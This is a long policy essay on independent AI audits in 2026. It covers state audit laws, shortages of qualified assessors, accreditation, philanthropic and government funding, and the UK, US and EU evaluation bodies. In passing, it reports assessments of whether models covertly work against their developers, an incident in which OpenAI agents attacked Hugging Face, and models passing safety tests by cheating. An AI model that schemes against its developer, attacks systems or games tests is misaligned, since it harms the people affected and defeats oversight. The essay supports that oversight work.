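A law can require independent assessments of AI developers without naming a test, so legislators don't have to commit to a method that may turn out to be unsound. But qualified auditors still have to carry them out. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026, and the first audits are due in 2028. A beginner who started three years of training that July would finish in mid-2029, too late for the first audits.

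If auditors are scarce when a requirement takes effect, companies may have to wait for an audit or pay higher fees. They may also settle for a superficial check, or hire an assessor that depends on them for most of its income. If enough companies complain, legislators may postpone the requirement. Which of these happens depends a good deal on how the rule is written.

### What the rules require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out that California and New York already had transparency and reporting rules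 for large developers but did not require an annual audit.

The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. The audit must also cover the developer's internal controls in detail. It doesn't have to include tests of the models, so a developer with a weak framework could follow it and get a good report.

The auditing firm needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of such models. The act requires no accreditation and sets no minimum number of experts. One well-known researcher could therefore lend credibility to several firms at once, although each report must list the people who worked on it.

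The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, but the company can make it read them on site and restrict note-taking. The company then publishes the report with redactions and has to explain what kind of information it removed and why. State officials also get a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

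California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers each applicant's expertise and independence. An earlier version would have set up a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law dropped that. The law does give developers a mild incentive to be audited, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can treat an audit against a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

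The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The summary describes fees, disclosures and rules of conduct but no examination of competence. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for 12 months after the audit.

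At national level, the only commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The clause on outside auditors, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), covers whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", but it doesn't specify how often audits should take place or what qualifications auditors need. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no common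 government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards.

### The assessments now under way

Outside assessors are already working inside two of the companies that signed. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers carried out the 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which amounts to 44 person-weeks, or a little less than one person-year. They set out to check a claim in Anthropic's risk report about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

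Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence the company cut from the published version was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. That may well be true, but the cuts meant outsiders could argue only about what was published. Rodriguez recounts that when the philosopher Toby Ord offered a different reading of the published test scores, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had relied mainly on the evidence Anthropic cut.

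METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered one co-author a job during the project. The co-author declined, and METR's updated policy would require someone in that position to step back from the work. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time, but METR acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, which is hard to avoid in such a small field.

Under a separate arrangement, Anthropic is giving six METR staff employee-level access, which it compares to bank supervision. Jacob Krell, the security professional who called this a pilot, objected in Global Security Mag that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and a process refined over decades. He wants the number of embedded staff to grow as the models become more capable. Unlike bank examiners, METR's staff also have access only at the company's discretion.

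OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms that OpenAI and the assessors published:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would catch them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey.
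- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

Apollo's terms give it some protection against redactions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't request a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

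In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of that promise, because the projects are brief, assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agree. They have a grievance, but one, Mikita Balesni, describes seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access.

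thezvi also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The Illinois auditors will have to check exactly that in 2028, so the current projects will give them less practice than the number of assessors suggests.

### How many people the work needs

Apollo's project uses six people for a third of a year, or two person-years of work. If ten developers each had three assessments of that size every year, the assessments would take 60 person-years. METR's roughly 35 staff could cover little more than half of that, even if they all worked only on assessments.

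The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Developers | Assessments per developer each year | Effort per assessment | Person-years needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | Six people for four months, as at Apollo | 60 |
| 10 | 1 | Six people for four months | 20 |
| 6 | 1 | Six people for four months | 12 |
| 10 | 3 | Four people for 11 weeks, as in METR's investigation | 25 |
| 10 | 1 | Three people for two months | 5 |
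| 10 | Continuous | Six people all year | 60 |

Illinois requires only one audit a year, and a compliance audit may take much less work than Apollo's project. Three people might complete a modest audit in two months. At that rate, auditing ten developers would take only five person-years. The country probably already has enough people for that. The severe shortage appears if auditors also have to investigate the models, or repeat their work whenever a company releases a new one.

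There is a good case for repeating audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. They would combine periodic deep assessments with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes, which would save some labour compared with repeating the full audit each time.

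These totals count only time spent on assessments, but assessors also write new tests, train recruits and take holidays. If they spend 60% of their time on assessments, 60 person-years of assessment require 100 people.

AI tools can do some of the reading. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it used about $400,000 of credits for running OpenAI's models, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Without the free credits, METR would have had to find $400,000 or read a lot more by hand. Thirty assessments a year at that price would cost $12 million in computing.

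### What happens when assessors are scarce

Suppose 40 people can do this work at the start of 2027, each spends 60% of their time on it, and their number grows by 20% a year. By the start of 2028 there are 48, enough for about 14 assessments a year the size of Apollo's. That is enough if the rules require ten a year, but if they require 30, the assessors fall 16 behind in the first year. The backlog then keeps growing until about the end of 2032, when it reaches 43 assessments. The starting numbers are guesses, but with demand that high, the backlog would grow for years even if the profession grew quickly.

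A developer that has to produce an audit every year can't wait, however, and is more likely to buy a smaller one. If the 48 assessors shared their time equally among 30 audits in 2028, each audit would get about one person-year, or six people for roughly two months instead of four. A shorter audit might still be useful if the auditors told readers what they had left out. The main danger is that readers couldn't tell from the report whether the audit had taken two months or four.

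Rising fees would bring some people into auditing. In the first few years, though, most of them would come from organisations that build tests or supervise junior researchers, and losing them would reduce the future supply of auditors. The fees could also be large compared with the penalties. Pay for two person-years at METR's highest advertised salary would be about $1 million, the same as the maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation. Few large companies would want the bad publicity of skipping an audit, but the penalty alone gives them little reason to buy a thorough one.

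An auditor's financial dependence on its clients is harder to see. With only about ten developers to audit, an assessment firm might have three clients of similar size and would lose a third of its income if one left. The Illinois rule against fees that depend on the result wouldn't help much, since a disappointed client can pay in full and choose another auditor the next year. Brundage and colleagues propose standardising the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One option is a common fund that all developers pay into and an independent body uses to pay auditors.

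### Levels of assurance and accreditation

If some audits are shallow and others deep, readers need to be able to tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess the organisation as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, and they call for research and pilots to make such audits possible.

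Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain business if developers had to buy such audits. The levels are still a good idea, because a regulator can require level 1 while assessors are scarce and a higher level later. Labeling each audit with its level also makes it harder for a company to pass off a quick review as a full investigation.

Brundage and colleagues want individual auditors to be accredited, and they also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could take accreditation away. Its standards would need final government approval. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

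Accreditation can reduce the supply of auditors before it increases it. Suppose 50 people now do the work, and a new examination initially qualifies 30 of them. Without accreditation, five more people would join each year. If a recognised qualification attracts 15 a year, it takes two years for the number of accredited auditors to match the number of auditors there would have been without the scheme. If it attracts only eight a year, it takes nearly seven years. The scheme also needs examiners, who at first would have to come from the same small group.

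The loss would be smaller if limited roles stayed open to everyone, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, since the 20 people who didn't qualify could still work under someone who did. That seems much better than barring them outright, especially while the examiners are still learning which skills matter. The proposal would also let small organisations combine their expertise or subcontract. For example, a firm that understands corporate governance could lead an audit and bring in METR or Apollo for the technical part.

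California's register sets a lower barrier, but its fees could matter for small assessors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run the scheme under the bill's July 2025 version. If fees covered all of that and only 50 auditors registered, each would pay at least $100,000 a year. With 1,000 auditors, each would pay at least $5,000. The true fee will probably be closer to $5,000 or below it, because the state may pay part of the cost and the law covers far more than the most advanced models. A university group that does one audit every two years may still decide not to register.

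The law exempts licensed accountants from some of the disclosure and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. The exemption should quickly bring in experienced auditors, whom Illinois will need to assess internal controls. Accountants can't do the technical work without help, so the shortage would then be worst among people who can judge whether a company's tests of its models are any good.

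### Medical devices and defence contractors

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices shows the risk of introducing stricter rules while auditors are scarce. Manufacturers had to get new certificates for many existing devices from "notified bodies", independent organisations that national authorities approve to check devices. The notified bodies also had to reapply for approval under tougher rules, which limited their number just as demand rose.

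When the European Commission proposed a delay in January 2023, it reported that notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between the start of 2023 and May 2024, and notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then. The EU postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, if manufacturers met certain conditions.

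Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so AI auditors won't face anything like 21,000 certificates. Their difficulty will be the depth of each audit. The EU had a strong reason to postpone because manufacturers can't sell a medical device without a valid certificate, and a long queue could have left hospitals without equipment. Illinois lets developers release models without waiting for an audit, so there will be less pressure to delay the rule and probably more temptation to do the audit badly.

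The US defence department has a similar problem with the cybersecurity of its suppliers. In its 2024 rule, it estimated that 76,598 companies would eventually need certification from an outside assessor. Certification lasts three years, so that comes to about 25,500 assessments a year. If each takes two assessors three weeks, the programme would need roughly 3,300 full-time assessors.

The department reduced the demand for assessors before the requirement took effect. The original 2020 plan would have required outside certification even at the lowest level of security, but a 2021 revision let companies at that level assess themselves. The 2024 rule puts about 139,000 companies, 63% of the total, in that group. The department also phased the requirement into contracts over three years. Letting suppliers with little sensitive information assess themselves was a sensible way to save scarce assessors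 for the others.

AI regulators can copy the phasing more easily than the self-assessment, because Illinois covers only the companies whose models pose the greatest risks. The defence assessors check companies at the main certified level against a published list of 110 security requirements, which a course can teach to someone with a background in computer security. Nobody has a comparable list for deciding whether a model would work against its developer, so a course could prepare people for an Illinois compliance audit much sooner than for Apollo's project.

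### Whether a deadline creates the profession

Supporters of early requirements reply that auditors won't appear until a law creates work for them, so legislators who wait for enough auditors may wait forever. A security engineer has little reason to retrain for a job that may never exist, and a firm that hires ten auditors before it has clients may go bankrupt. If the law set a fixed date for audits to begin, both could plan.

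According to training figures, fellowships already produce more junior researchers than employers will hire, so some of the people an audit profession needs are looking for work now. A predictable income from audits would let assessment firms hire them and pay experienced staff to supervise them. Donors who fund fellowships can rarely promise the fellows a career afterwards.

A deadline doesn't shorten the time it takes to train assessors. Medical device companies and notified bodies had seven years' notice, from 2017 to 2024, and still weren't ready. Each postponement also weakens the next deadline, because firms that hired early have to pay staff to wait, while more sceptical competitors lose nothing. A deadline is only useful if people believe it, and they are more likely to believe one that assessors can meet.

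Legislators could therefore set the dates early and expand the audit work gradually. The Illinois compliance audit is a reasonable start for 2028, because it needs few people and can use existing auditors of corporate governance. A later amendment could require assessors to examine some of the company's model tests, and another after that could require independent tests at level 2. Each step should have its own date, with at least two or three years' notice for the parts that need experienced AI researchers.

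Audits can also train people if someone insists on it. If one of the six members of every team in the 30-assessment example were a trainee, the assessments would provide ten person-years of supervised experience a year, with real evidence that no course could offer. Companies will have doubts about giving beginners access to their secrets, and the Illinois act lets them impose confidentiality requirements on auditors. A foundation could pay for the trainees' salaries and security training, so that an assessment firm on a fixed fee has no financial reason to leave them out.

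## How philanthropists and governments have divided their money

A foundation that paid for trainees on audit teams could fairly record the grant as either training or evaluation, which makes it hard to total a funder's spending on each. This problem matters most for Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money.

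### Two-thirds for evaluations, or much less

In autumn 2024 an outside reader sorted the technical AI safety grants in Open Philanthropy's database by subject, mostly from their names. The database listed $28 million in grants for that year, of which about 68%, or $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. The other $9 million went to everything else, including research on how models work internally and how to keep them under control. Funding for work other than evaluations had fallen by about 80% since 2022, which implies a 2022 total of roughly $45 million.

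A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy agreed with most of this but pointed out that the year had two months left and that some approved grants were not yet in the database. The drop was therefore smaller than it looked. Many of the evaluation grants also came from a single request for proposals on testing language models, so the 68% partly reflects one campaign in one year.

Another reader noticed a bigger gap. Open Philanthropy paid for much of its training in technical AI safety out of a separate budget for "capacity building", which the count had left out. The evaluation share depends heavily on how much of that budget belongs in the total. The amounts added here are illustrative:

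| Training money added to the $28 million | Share going to evaluations |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| $10 million | 50% |
| $20 million | 40% |
| $40 million | 28% |

Open Philanthropy appears to favour tests over everything else combined if no training money is added, but adding $20 million puts its spending on training above its spending on tests. Adding the whole capacity-building budget would overstate spending on training, because that budget also covered risks other than AI.

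Some of the evaluation grants probably trained people as well. If a third of the $19 million paid doctoral students who learned to do research by building a benchmark, more than $6 million of it also funded training.

The same reader divided the grants into "direct" work, meant to make systems safer now, and "investment", meant to bring benefits later. Evaluations and training both counted as investment, and together they made up most of the total. The reader worried that testing would give people an excellent understanding of how dangerous systems emerge without preventing anyone from building them. The grantmaker replied that test results can persuade companies and governments to put more effort into safeguards, especially when the results show a trend. Classifying the grants more carefully wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about how people react to bad news.

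The 2024 share is also a poor guide to the funder's current spending. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them, which spread its money well beyond benchmarks. Three people on its technical safety team assessed more than $140 million of grants that year. Some of the increase over 2024 is real, but the 2024 total was incomplete and may have covered a narrower set of grants.

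Coefficient now divides its work into funds for particular causes, including AI safety, and invites donors who can give more than $250,000 a year to join them. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that Coefficient might grow a lot. The clearest sign of growth that month was outside AI safety. Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion.

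### The Anthropic pledges

Berger was speaking before Anthropic went public. According to an Associated Press report on KSL, the company was valued at $1.5 trillion at its stock market debut. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, which would be worth $75 billion at the debut valuation, into a new public benefit fund.

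In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the same pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge's value nearly tripled in about eight months, although nobody had promised a larger share. A fall in the share price could reduce it just as fast.

It may be years before this money pays researchers' salaries. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, they may put the money into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and lets them choose charities later. American law sets no deadline for choosing, so a founder could keep the 80% promise and still take decades to distribute the money.

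The donors could also give to many other causes. KSL describes charities working on global poverty and wild animal welfare preparing for Anthropic money, and the US Treasury secretary expects at least one co-founder to give to a savings scheme for American children. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks AI wealth may give donors more urgency than earlier fortunes did, but he counts few technology executives who have given everything away.

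Similar promises to charities have failed before. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, groups lost grants they expected from its founder's foundation, and some had to return money. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio told Transformer that donations from Anthropic shares would be safer because the employees earned the shares legitimately, so nobody could claw the donations back. That protection covers only donations a charity has already received, so one that hires staff because of a pledge could still be left without the money to pay them.

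GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is arranging a larger supply of the mobile phones recipients need to receive the money, so that it can grow quickly if donations arrive. A training programme could prepare in a similar way by lining up mentors and research managers now and signing contracts with them only when it has the funds.

The source of the money matters more for some grants than for others. METR won't take money from AI companies, and Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations to potential reviewers. A donor who still holds Anthropic shares loses money if a review hurts the company. Critics expect such donors to avoid groups that want to stop or slow AI development. Holly Elmore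 of PauseAI US has already accused Coefficient, whose main funders, Moskovitz and Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic, of refusing her group money to serve Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally.

Nobody has shown that donors with Anthropic money have changed a grant decision. Still, their money would create less of a conflict of interest if it paid for fellowships, research managers and basic research rather than for the people who audit Anthropic. Other philanthropists could then shift money towards the auditors.

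### Thirty to sixty people who assess grants

By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously assess AI safety grants. They have to judge whether a research plan makes sense, whether the applicant can carry it out, and whether the project could do harm. This takes much the same skills as being a good senior researcher, so grant assessors are scarce for the same reasons senior researchers are.

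Coefficient's three technical grant assessors handled about $47 million each in 2025. At that rate, it is possible to work out how many assessors the co-founders' $112 billion would need if they gave it away evenly over ten years:

| Share of the pledges going to AI safety | Money each year | Extra assessors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $112 million | 2 |
| 5% | $560 million | 12 |
| 10% | $1.1 billion | 24 |
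| 30% | $3.4 billion | 72 |

The field could probably find two more assessors without much trouble. If it needed 72, it would have to more than double the number of people doing this work worldwide. Because $47 million per assessor is already a heavy workload, the field would need even more assessors if donors wanted them to look closely at small or unfamiliar applicants.

Busy assessors prefer to make large grants to organisations they already know. A funder can give $5 million to an established evaluation team in one decision, but giving the same sum to new researchers in $100,000 grants takes 50. Applicants complain that some funders take more than four months to decide and depend on personal networks in London and the San Francisco area. These practices favour organisations that are already large, but not necessarily testing over training, because a funder can also give $5 million to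 an existing fellowship, which then selects the fellows itself.

More money won't help those organisations much if they have no room to grow. METR has trouble hiring, so doubling its income would mostly raise its bank balance or its salaries. The shortage would then be of people who can find promising groups that nobody has funded yet.

Prizes rely less on assessors, because the funder only has to recognise a good result. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a crewed craft to space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams competed and together spent more than $100 million. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation used a related method for vaccines, promising $1.5 billion to subsidise doses that met a set standard.

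A spaceflight prize is easy to judge because a spacecraft either reaches space or doesn't. A prize for making an AI system safe would need a test that measures safety, and the field would need the prize much less if it had such a test. Prizes would suit narrower tasks, such as reproducing a published result or showing that a model can pass a safety test by cheating. They are a poor way to fund training because they don't provide a supervisor or a reliable income for the three years a graduate would need.

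Hiring assessors takes people away from research and supervision, but it could still be worthwhile. In the earlier example of how the field grows, a senior researcher supervises three juniors. The same person assessing $47 million of grants a year would influence hundreds of posts, though probably with less benefit to each. The case for hiring assessors is strong while money is sitting unspent, but much weaker if the pledges never turn into donations, leaving the new assessors little to give away.

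### Britain paid for a staff first

Governments don't depend on share prices to raise money, and they have spent it in quite different orders. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in late 2023, without the power to block a release or force a company to hand over a model. The institute spent its money on technical staff useful enough that companies would choose to cooperate.

The government's 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury did not say what period the new money covers, so it is hard to tell how much it adds each year.

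According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the institute has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff. It therefore has up to twice as much per employee to spend on salaries, computing or outside experts. Its recruits include people with influence elsewhere in government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director.

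The staff have produced much of what other evaluators now use, including the Inspect software and a working procedure for testing new models. They also found several vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic list in their public documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. Transformer notes that the companies credit none to the American centre in those documents. That is decent evidence of useful work, but the companies choose what to list, and a government may keep its most sensitive findings secret.

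Britain also pays for research outside the institute. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 the Alignment Project had £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 each if they receive the whole sum. It planned a second round of grants for that summer.

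A grant from the Alignment Project can come with computing power and regular advice from the institute's scientists. This makes the grant partly a training programme, at least for the younger members of each team. The advice takes up the time of scientists who would otherwise be testing models or supervising colleagues, so the institute can't expand this support just by raising more money.

OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic also contributed. The institute tests both companies' models, which is the kind of overlap METR tries to avoid. The conflict of interest would be worse if the companies paid the testers, but the grants go to outside researchers. It is growing in other parts of the budget, though. The government is putting £100 million into a new laboratory for detecting biological threats, which will also get up to £200 million in free use of OpenAI's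 and Anthropic's models.

Britain has delayed the binding rules for the most powerful models that the Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto. Two years after that promise, the institute still depended on companies' consent.

### The United States kept its centre small

The Biden administration created the American centre as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, though CAISI remains the more familiar name. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops standards that are mostly voluntary for companies.

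CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The budget agreement, as Federal Budget IQ quotes it, required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement but allowed "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI. A two-year government loan brought CAISI's funds for 2026 to about $15 million. The computing credits for METR's Hugging Face investigation equal 4% of CAISI's regular annual budget.

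Despite this, CAISI hired some excellent people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment. It has had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His successor resigned within months, and by November the head of NIST was filling in. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) adds that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials.

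In June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The centre's influence inside government seems limited too. It apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable days before the government restricted their export, but Transformer found that the president's advisers and business leaders influenced that decision far more than the tests did. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which is relevant to Transformer's argument for a stronger evaluation agency.

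NIST has continued its work on evaluation with draft guidance on automated benchmarks. In July 2026, it also launched a system that grades models on unpublished data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), which should make it less likely that models have already seen the answers.

#### H.R. 9363

Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and rename it again. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorises $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations law, and it could provide less.

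The bill would let the government hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them up to the vice-president's salary, which is far below METR's top advertised salary. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has told Congress that government struggles to recruit evaluators who could easily earn more elsewhere, and he would like them to come for limited "tours of duty". This could work for an engineer with savings and a strong sense of public service, but frequent departures would make it harder for the government to build up experience.

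Other provisions would keep the centre weak. It would have no regulatory power, and its director could choose whether to publish an assessment. The centre couldn't publish information a company had given it without the company's consent, and no federal or state government could use that information to regulate the company. Companies will probably share more on those terms, but the centre might learn of a serious danger and be unable to warn the regulator who could act on it.

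The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none in June, according to its official record. Obernolte had proposed raising the money to $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment, saying it was impossible to know yet what the centre would need. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million, and both explanations may be true. A broader draft of the legislation would have provided $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which matches Obernolte's figure. He also withdrew an amendment that would have let the centre hire as many experts as its work required.

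The committee approved a separate bill, H.R. 9334, that would fund fellowships and training for people who build, test and govern AI systems. A third bill, H.R. 2385, would give more researchers access to computing power and data. The committee treated people, tests and computing as needs that go together, but Congress would still have to choose among them when it writes a budget.

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of these bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plenty of Democratic interest in AI oversight but no settled plan.

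Funding for fiscal 2027 is no more certain. Congress had not passed any regular spending bill when the year began on 1 October (The Vanguard USA, *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, 2026). A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, largely at the previous year's levels. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of the relevant bill on 12 November. CAISI has therefore presumably started its fourth year on $10 million, while the number of models it needs to test keeps growing.

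Some legislators want an agency other than CAISI to review AI models. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would require government reviews before a powerful model's release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules and the National Security Agency would carry out the reviews. Testing is now voluntary under a presidential order from June 2026. If the bill became law, the legal power to require tests would belong to an agency with far more money and secrecy than CAISI, and CAISI's experts might have to move there to be useful.

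### Europe legislated and then waited

The European Union started with a law, the AI Act, which took effect in August 2024 and set duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Most of those duties were due to apply from August 2026, and the rest, for AI inside products like medical devices, from August 2027.

Companies were meant to have European standards by then. A firm that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the act. Other firms can still prove compliance in their own way, but this costs more and is less certain. In May 2023, before the act passed, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Legislators can't speed up the drafting by setting a date, because much of it depends on volunteers lent by their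 employers.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties because standards and guidance were late and some member states had not appointed enforcement authorities. It argued that companies would face much higher costs if the duties applied before this support was ready. The Commission first wanted the countdown to begin only once it had confirmed that standards or other help were available, with a final date in case they never were. The version that became law in 2026 instead delayed most of the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rest by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

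The original design is good evidence that missing standards were a real reason for the postponement and not only an excuse. But the postponement was also part of a wider package to reduce regulation, and businesses had lobbied for relief. Because the dates are fixed, the duties will apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are finished.

The act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, including the most advanced ones, still applied on schedule from August 2025. In place of formal standards, the EU had independent experts draft a Code of Practice. The code appeared about two months late and is vague in places, but it gave developers guidance before the duties began.

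The Commission also created an AI Office to supervise those developers. It planned for about 140 staff and reported more than 125 in 2025, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists. The office is several times the size of METR, but many of its staff promote European research and industry or help to apply the rest of the act, so far fewer of them can test a model. In 2025, a year after the act was passed, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside work on the evaluations needed under it, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

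### What the three cases can tell a funder

The three governments' results are easier to compare side by side:

| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What came first | Technical staff and tests | A small centre in a standards agency | Legal duties |
| Money | £240 million, then £120 million more | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Over 125 posts and about €9 million for outside evaluation work |
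| Produced | Inspect, model tests, research grants | Draft guidance and tests, with publication of model assessments now stopped | The AI Act and a Code of Practice |
| Delayed | Binding rules | More money and a legal basis | High-risk duties |
| Hired | Senior technical and intelligence staff | Strong researchers, but no lasting director | Lawyers, economists and technical staff |

Britain's institute has achieved the most in technical work, and other countries' evaluators use its tools, but this doesn't prove that Britain chose the best order. Britain spent far more on its centre than the United States did, and an American centre with six times the money might have done as well while starting from standards. Britain's institute has also had support from governments of both main parties, whereas CAISI lost a director partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former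 employer. Pay also differs, because an American agency competes directly with the richest AI companies for staff who live nearby.

The governments also had different goals. A British tester succeeds by finding a flaw in a new model. The EU's high-risk rules mostly protect people from harm by ordinary products, and their success will depend on whether job applicants and patients are treated better years from now, so even a perfect count of vulnerabilities wouldn't show which approach had done more good. The three cases differ in at least four large ways, and someone could use them to support almost any order they favoured.

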